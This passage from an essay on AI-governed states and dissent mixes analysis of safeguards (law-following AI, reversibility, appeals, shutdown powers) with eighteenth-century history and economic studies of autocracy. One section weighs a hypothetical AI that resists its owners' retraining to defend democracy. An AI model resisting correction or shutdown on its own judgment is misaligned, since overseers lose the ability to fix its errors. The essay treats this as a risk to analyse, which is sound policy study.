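Written rules also depend on the company that writes them. Klaassen and Schroeder argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* (2026) that calling Anthropic's document a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape the model and who answers for it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as an alignment tool that creates no legal liability. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, but wants to know who is in charge of changing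 it. Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that training may not produce the behavior they describe, and that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit the document. A government might want a specialized model of this kind.

### AI that follows the law

Public law is harder for a company to rewrite. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever controls them, without fear of prison. They think this safeguard matters most in government and that the state should require it in some cases.

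Law-following agents would act at the last step of the slide into suppressing dissent, when a ruler needs someone to carry out the suppression. A law-following clerk in Joseph II's Vienna would have refused to destroy the bookseller Wucherer's stock or to collect more than the legal fine from him.

But Joseph could change the law by signing a patent, and the same clerk would then have enforced the new rules exactly as written. In India, Indira Gandhi had the president formally declare the Emergency. Law-following AI protects critics only as well as the law does, and only if someone other than the ruler makes and interprets that law. Designers could have the agents put constitutional rights above ordinary statutes and decrees. The agents would then need a court to say what those rights are, or would have to act as judges themselves.

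### Trials, expiry dates and appeals

Designers can also limit how a planner acts, whatever its goal. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that agents should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The 2026 revision made this a user-level principle, which the user can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. The change could matter a good deal if the user is an official who doesn't want side effects disclosed.

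Reversible steps do less harm when they go wrong, but they can make a planner less tolerant of dissent. In the water example, a planner with 80 percent confidence let its opponents speak because it put the benefit at 24 units and the loss at 18. If engineers could easily undo a bad system, so that the loss from a flaw fell from 200 units to 20, the benefit of letting opponents speak would fall to 6 and the planner would ban the meetings. Critics would be less useful to it because mistakes would matter less. But this calculation omits the fact that someone has to report a mistake before anyone will undo it, so a designer who relies on reversibility needs to protect the people who would report it.

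Small trials work better. Suppose the planner rebuilds the water supply in only a tenth of the city. The gain, the possible loss and the harm from delay all fall to a tenth, but the burden of policing a ban stays at 4 units. Even at 95 percent confidence, the comparison is now 4.5 to 1.95 in favor of tolerating the opposition. A trial gives the planner less to lose by listening and gives critics results they can point to. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on those results; the Chinese government, for example, made little use of Liang Zhongtang's trial in Yicheng.

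An expiry date also spares critics from having to persuade a government to repeal a policy, because its supporters have to persuade everyone to renew it. China's one-child limit had no expiry date and lasted thirty-five years. Expiry dates are weaker when renewal becomes routine. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but after two short extensions it made fourteen of them permanent. An AI planner that wrote the evaluation before each renewal could keep any policy in force, so someone else should write it.

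Appeals stop a planner from deciding for itself which objections are reasonable. Abiri wants review with published deadlines, access for the reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual decision. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why correcting the rule matters. From 2016, the government demanded repayment of welfare benefits using an automated calculation that spread people's annual income evenly across the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the independent appeals tribunal, ruled several times that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government did not challenge the rulings, so they stayed unpublished, and it kept sending other people demands based on the same calculation until 2019.

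An appeal body is independent only if the planner cannot control what information it sees. Reviewers who read the planner's summary of a case, or ask a copy of the same model for advice, are likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. Reviewers also need the power to delay decisions, and staff in a hurry must not be able to skip that delay the way staff skipped the warnings in Project Cybersyn.

### Accepting correction or defending open politics

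These protections are useless if whoever controls the AI can remove them. One response is to build a system that defends open politics even against its owners. Such a system would resist a president who ordered it to stop counting opposition votes and then tried to retrain it. The opposite response is to build a system that accepts every correction, so that people can fix its mistakes.

The first kind of system could become the ruler it is supposed to prevent. If its designers gave it a mistaken idea of open politics, nobody could correct it. If an opposition party campaigned to change how the system worked, the system might mistake the campaign for an attack on democracy and suppress it. The second kind would let that party make the change after winning an election, but it would also let a president use the system against the party before the election. Making a system uncertain about its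 objective does not solve the problem, since it can stop deferring once it has learned enough.

Anthropic has chosen a middle position in which Claude may refuse but not resist. Askell and colleagues rank human oversight above Claude's other ethical principles during the current period of AI development, and ask Claude not to undermine it "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The water planner's tolerance, by contrast, ended once its confidence passed a threshold. If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but should still not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape or fight retraining. Askell and colleagues accept that this rules out resistance even where it would be right, because people cannot yet verify an AI's motives well enough to trust it to judge when that is.

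OpenAI asks for much the same. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Model Spec requires models to support correction and shutdown, and to flag disagreements and signs that someone has compromised their oversight. The 2025 version also told them not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

If a model refuses an order but does not resist retraining, its refusal lasts only until the owner retrains it. The refusal still delays the owner and forces them to involve engineers, who could object or talk to a journalist.

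Designers could reduce the conflict by separating the power to stop a system from the power to redirect it. A president who wants to use an AI against critics usually needs it to do something new, so stopping it is seldom enough. Suppose a court, a legislature and the company could each halt the system alone, but changing its rules on dissent required all three to agree in public. If each has a 20 percent chance of being controlled by someone who wants to silence critics, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three are is 0.8 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a dominant party may capture the legislature and then the court.

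Under the same arrangement, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of the three falls into the wrong hands and can shut the system down. A city can tolerate that risk if its engineers still know how to run the water supply themselves. If they don't, anyone who can stop the system can extort the city by threatening to do so, and honest officials will be afraid to stop it even when they should.

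## Institutions that resisted suppression, and what they cost

In many parts of Europe, the estates could stall almost any of a monarch's plans by refusing taxes. They defended their own privileges at least as firmly as they defended anyone's right to object.

### Sweden's press law of 1766

Sweden gave up absolute monarchy after Charles XII died in 1718. Power passed to the Riksdag, an assembly of four estates (nobles, clergy, burghers and peasants), and to a Council that answered to it. Two loose parties, the Hats and the Caps, competed to control both.

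Swedish politicians supported press freedom most when they were in opposition or needed it themselves. *An indispensable means in a free state* (Nordin, 2025) gives the example of Anders Johan von Höpken, who led the Hat government. In 1755 Höpken defended press freedom because the king's supporters objected to a Hat journal. Four years later he presided over the court that questioned Peter Forsskål, a young philosopher, about an eight-page pamphlet on civil liberty. The censor had approved the pamphlet, and the court could not tell Forsskål which law he had broken. Among other things, it objected that the pamphlet was cheap and in Swedish, so ordinary people could read it.

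The Caps won the election of 1765 and set up a committee to draft a press law. One of its members, the chaplain Anders Chydenius, wanted a law that a new government would find hard to repeal. *His Majesty's Gracious Ordinance Regarding the Freedom of Writing* (2016), an English translation by Ian Giles and Peter Graves, gives the text the king signed on December 2, 1766. The ordinance abolished censorship before printing for everything except theology, and made it lawful to print whatever it did not expressly forbid. Anyone could obtain and publish most official records, including how each judge had voted, and an official who obstructed this could lose his post. But the Riksdag also protected itself, with a fine for challenging the fundamental laws and a possible death penalty for insulting the Estates.

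The nobles voted against the law, mainly because they thought public access to records conflicted with the constitution. Constitutional changes needed the consent of all four estates, so the law passed only as an ordinary one. Its drafters tried to make up for this by comparing its permanence to that of "an unalterable Constitution" and having the king promise that not even he would permit the slightest limitation.

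The law worked well for more than five years. Between February 1767 and July 1772 the Council received 86 requests for documents and granted 72 of them in full. Nordin finds that the number of titles printed each year nearly doubled, from about 450 to more than 850. Nearly 600 of the 749 political pamphlets he counts from 1760 to 1779 came out from 1767 to 1772.

Many of the pamphlets attacked the nobles, and by 1771 the other three estates were trying to extend noble privileges to everybody, which would have made the privileges worthless. The nobles had been the crown's firmest opponents and were the people best placed to defend the free press, but the attacks it published helped turn them into supporters of the young king, Gustav III. He seized power on August 19, 1772, and two days later read the Estates a constitution he had drafted himself. They accepted it after one hearing, with armed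 soldiers outside the hall. Nordin thinks the nobles' consent was probably the main reason the coup succeeded.

In 1774 Gustav issued a new press law. He copied most of the old text, but a few small changes reversed its meaning, so that the authorities could prosecute anything the law did not expressly allow. He also restored the death penalty for seditious writing and made printers liable too. He did not bring back censorship before printing, and he praised the free press for telling the sovereign about abuses. He drafted a letter to Voltaire boasting of his liberalism but apparently never sent it. According to The Local's *Five things to know about Sweden's pioneering free press act* (2016), the law changed about 20 times between 1767 and 1844, and in 1790 it became illegal to write about the French Revolution in periodicals.

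Gustav's first proclamation after the coup banned the old party names, supposedly to end the country's divisions. This comes close to treating dissent as inefficiency. But he had already taken power by force, so ambition explains his conduct at least as well as concern for the public does.

### Leopold II in Tuscany and Vienna

Leopold, Joseph II's younger brother, ruled Tuscany as grand duke from 1765 to 1790. According to The World of the Habsburgs' *The short-term emperor and would-be reformer*, some historians consider him the first constitutionally minded ruler in European history. He worked for years on a constitution that would have given Tuscans a representative assembly, but he never enacted it.

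Accounts differ on why he failed. The Botstiber Institute's *Constitutional Connections* says that his adviser Francesco Maria Gianni doubted that Tuscans were ready, that Leopold probably came to agree, and that he had given up by 1782. It quotes Leopold's notes on Pennsylvania's constitution, where he wrote that good government would require leaders to be "angels". James Madison made a similar remark in 1788, but used it to argue for checks on government. The World of the Habsburgs' *Pietro Leopoldo, Grand Duke of Tuscany* says that Joseph, who planned to absorb Tuscany into the rest of the monarchy, prevented the constitution's adoption. Both obstacles may have been real, but another draft dates from 1787, so Leopold's doubts cannot have ended the project in 1782.

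When Grand Duke Peter Leopold left for Vienna in 1790, he published a report on his government of Tuscany with figures for revenue and spending. Publishing it was unusual for an absolute ruler, but he did so by choice, and his subjects had no right to demand another.

In Vienna, Leopold inherited a monarchy that had lost Belgium and nearly lost Hungary. He invited the provincial estates to present their grievances and repealed his brother's tax and serfdom patent. He also called the Hungarian diet, the kingdom's assembly, for the first time in 25 years. Under the laws it passed in 1790 and 1791, the king shared the power to legislate with the diet, could not govern by decree, and had to summon it every three years.

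The new emperor, Leopold, also inherited the police. In his briefing of March 1790, Pergen asked Leopold for a private hearing "anytime and anywhere", as Joseph had allowed. Leopold wanted to bring the police back under the law, and Pergen resigned in 1791.

Leopold was less liberal toward writers. Bachleitner reports that Leopold let authors bypass the censors to attack the nobility, with whom he was then bargaining. But his decree of September 1, 1790, banned anything that weakened obedience to the sovereign, and his police watched foreigners they suspected of revolutionary agitation. He pardoned the bookseller Wucherer, then expelled him for good in 1791 after more violations. Censors banned 68 titles in 1790 and 85 in 1791. Allowing for missing monthly lists, the 1790 rate was about the same as in Joseph's last full year, and the 1791 rate was roughly a quarter higher.

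Leopold died in March 1792, after two years in Vienna. His restraint of the police ended almost at once because it had depended on him, but the Hungarian laws lasted much longer, since the nobles who had bargained for them were still there.

### Absolutism guided by opinion in Denmark-Norway

No estates met in Denmark-Norway after 1660 to bargain with the crown, but the law code of 1683 confirmed the right to petition it, as Munck notes in *Petitions and ‘legitimate’ engagement with power in absolutist Denmark 1660–1800*. In 1958 the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip argued that a theory of "opinion-guided absolutism" had developed there in the eighteenth century. The king kept all legal power, but he was supposed to follow enlightened public opinion, which writers would form and convey to him. If this worked, a country could benefit from criticism without giving anybody a veto.

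There is decent evidence for the theory. *The introduction and consolidation of absolute monarchy*, an account on danmarkshistorien.dk, reports that after about 1750 people increasingly expected the state to listen to public opinion. Thomas Munck's study of the Copenhagen press, *Absolute Monarchy in Later Eighteenth-Century Denmark* (1998), finds that a convincing public debate developed only slowly after Struensee ended censorship in 1770. Once a new government settled the political crisis of 1784, it felt secure enough to tolerate moderate debate and even came to rely on it. Well into the 1790s, most of the writing Munck sampled still treated absolutism as a good route to reform.

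In a 2014 book on censorship in Denmark-Norway, the Norwegian historian Øystein Rian takes a much darker view, arguing that fear and self-censorship kept public debate narrow until the union ended in 1814. Munck's finding fits either account. Danish writers may have praised absolutism because it was reforming the country, or because they knew what they could safely print.

The government's response to bolder criticism supports Rian's view. In 1799, partly under pressure from Russia, it issued a harsh press law, and a court exiled the satirist Peter Andreas Heiberg. Public opinion could guide the king only while he wanted it to, and no assembly or independent court could object when he stopped listening.

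### What held and what gave way

Rulers find it harder to get rid of many local assemblies than a single central one. Francis, Leopold's son, stopped calling the Hungarian diet after 1812 and in the early 1820s demanded recruits and higher taxes by decree. Many of the dozens of county assemblies that ran Hungary's local government refused to cooperate, and Francis had to summon the diet again in 1825. The Swedish Riksdag had more formal power than the Hungarian diet, but it met in one city, so Gustav III needed only enough soldiers to surround it.

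Courts were less reliable in resisting suppression. In 1771 a Swedish pamphlet called *The Commoner Soldier* accused noble officers of beating their men and abandoning them in battle. Its probable author, Lars Anders Chierlin, published documents to support the charges, and the Svea Court of Appeal acquitted him. After the coup ended the Riksdag's supremacy, the same court declared that free expression was incompatible with the new form of government, because officials now answered to the king instead of the people. The government confiscated the pamphlet in May 1773.

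Published records help critics most when somebody outside the government can insist on seeing them. When the Swedish Council refused to release the minutes of one case, the Riksdag overruled it and the minutes appeared in print. France's finance minister, Jacques Necker, published royal accounts voluntarily in 1781. They showed a surplus of about ten million livres but left out most of the cost of France's war in America, and readers had no way to check the rest.

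Several centers of power also help, provided that one of them gains something by protecting the critic. In 1760 the Swedish chancery tried to block a 700-page treatise by Anders Nordencrantz, a long-time campaigner for a free press. He complained to the Riksdag, to which he had addressed the book, and it ordered the chancery to release the treatise. Soviet ministries were also rivals and stopped each other's projects for years, but none of them stood to gain from protecting striking locomotive workers.

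A ruler who can lose office safely has less to fear from critics. The Hats lost power in 1765 and won it back four years later, and Indira Gandhi returned to office three years after accepting defeat in 1977. A king who can lose office only by dying has good reason to treat hostile pamphlets as the start of a conspiracy. Gustav III's opponents had no lawful way to remove him, and in 1792 a group of nobles had him shot.

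### What the estates blocked

The burden of these protections often fell on the poor. After Leopold gave up Joseph's tax and serfdom patent to make peace with the estates, most peasants in the central provinces still owed labor to their lords until the revolution of 1848. Hungarian nobles also kept their exemption from ordinary taxes until that year.

Denmark's absolute monarchy treated its peasants better. In 1788 it began to abolish a rule that tied peasant men to the estate where they were born. When 103 landowners in Jutland protested in 1790, they could only complain to the crown because they had no assembly in which to block the reform. This comparison would have given Bohemian peasants little reason to admire their own assembly of estates.

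This is a serious argument for an unchecked reformer. But the Hungarian diet mostly represented nobles, while Swedish peasants had their own estate, which voted for the press law without reservations and helped to attack noble privilege. Letting more people take part in a check on the ruler can therefore reduce the harm it does. The Swedish nobles' support for the coup suggests that this is also risky, because groups that lose their privileges may come to prefer a king.

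### Do unchecked rulers make countries richer?

Today's admirers of unchecked reformers usually point to economic growth. China under Deng Xiaoping, Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and South Korea under Park Chung Hee all grew extraordinarily fast. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) quotes the economist Gary Becker, who argued that visionary leaders can accomplish more in autocracies because legislatures, courts and the media do not constrain them. He added that bad autocrats can also do more damage.

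Easterly starts from earlier findings that autocracies and democracies grew at about the same rate on average, but that growth varied much more among autocracies. Most growth miracles therefore happen under autocrats, and people easily mistake this for evidence that autocrats produce miracles. In an invented example, 8 of 80 autocracies boom and 16 collapse, while 1 of 20 democracies booms. Autocracies account for eight of the nine booms, but an autocracy is twice as likely to collapse as to boom.

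Easterly found that growth varied far more within autocrats' terms than between them, and that high growth tended to fade. If great leaders caused the booms, growth should instead differ a lot from one autocrat to another and be fairly steady under each. The best evidence against him is a 2005 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democrats, which suggests that individual autocrats do matter. Easterly accepts that the method is rigorous but considers the effect too small and too brief to explain a growth miracle.

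Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, counted the autocrats whose countries had significantly better or worse economic growth. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they compared average growth under each of 661 autocrats with the sample average. If differences between leaders were pure luck, about 2.5 percent of autocrats would look significantly good and 2.5 percent significantly bad.

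| | Expected by chance | All autocrats | In power more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth significantly above average | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Growth significantly below average | 2.5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The share of good autocrats is close enough to 2.5 percent that chance could explain it. There are clearly too many bad ones for chance to explain, although the evidence is weaker for the long-serving group. Rizio and Skali then compared growth before and after the good autocrats took power and found no improvement over the next five or ten years, so these rulers seem to have inherited their booms. The result is fairly convincing because choosing rulers whose countries grew fast should make an improvement easier to find. For the same reason, their finding that growth fell when bad autocrats took over is less convincing.

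The method would miss many competent rulers, since growth is so erratic that a modest improvement over a few years looks like luck. It also measures income, which is only part of welfare, and does not distinguish a kind ruler from a selfish one who profits from growth. However, official figures probably make autocrats look better than they are. Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite measurements of light at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about a third.

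Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson asked a different question in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), namely what happens to income after a country changes its system. They studied about 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, using the equation

*y*ₜ = *βD*ₜ + *γ*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *γ*₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

where *y* is the logarithm of income per person and *D* is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. Countries often become democratic after a slump, when income would probably have recovered anyway, so the equation takes account of income in the previous four years. Democracy raised income by about 0.8 percent in the first year. Because about 96 percent of any gain carries over to the next year, the effect builds up over decades to roughly 0.8/(1 − 0.96), or 20 percent.

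This is a large effect, but it rests on the assumption that nothing else affecting growth tends to change along with the political system. A peace agreement that brings both elections and investors would violate that assumption. The result also depends on which countries count as democracies. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, repeated the analysis with eight common classifications of countries and found a significant loss from autocracy in five of them.

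Blattman and colleagues then separated autocracies ruled by one person or a small group, such as Mobutu's Zaire, from those in which a party or other institution limits the leader, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party. Average growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutional autocracies and 1.4 percent under personal rule. In the full analysis, institutional autocracies did about as well as democracies. Personal rule did significantly worse in only three of seven tests, partly because researchers disagree about which regimes are personal. Blattman and colleagues conclude that if autocracy does reduce growth, the loss is concentrated in countries under personal rule.

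This is strong evidence against relying on a lone reformer whom nobody can restrain. It is much weaker evidence that free criticism makes countries rich. China after Mao counts as relatively institutional, and its economy grew enormously while officials enforced the one-child limit. A party committee that can overrule its leader may prevent ruinous economic decisions even if villagers are not allowed to complain.

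### Governments that use AI

None of these studies covers AI, but some of the AI research discussed earlier may help explain why the old checks worked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because states need them, and the estates' power fits that argument. Brabant could deny Joseph taxes, and the Hungarian counties could deny Francis recruits. Gustav III needed soldiers outside the hall and nobles who would go along with him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to replace that kind of help. If a government drew its revenue from automated companies and its force from machines, an assembly could have every legal right the Hungarians won in 1791 and still have nothing to withhold that the government needed.

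Sweden's open records may carry over better to AI governance, since a court or journalist could examine an AI system's decisions much as Swedes examined the Council's minutes. But Peterson's warning applies, because officials can also study the system to learn which abuses will pass, and they can usually run far more tests than a critic can.
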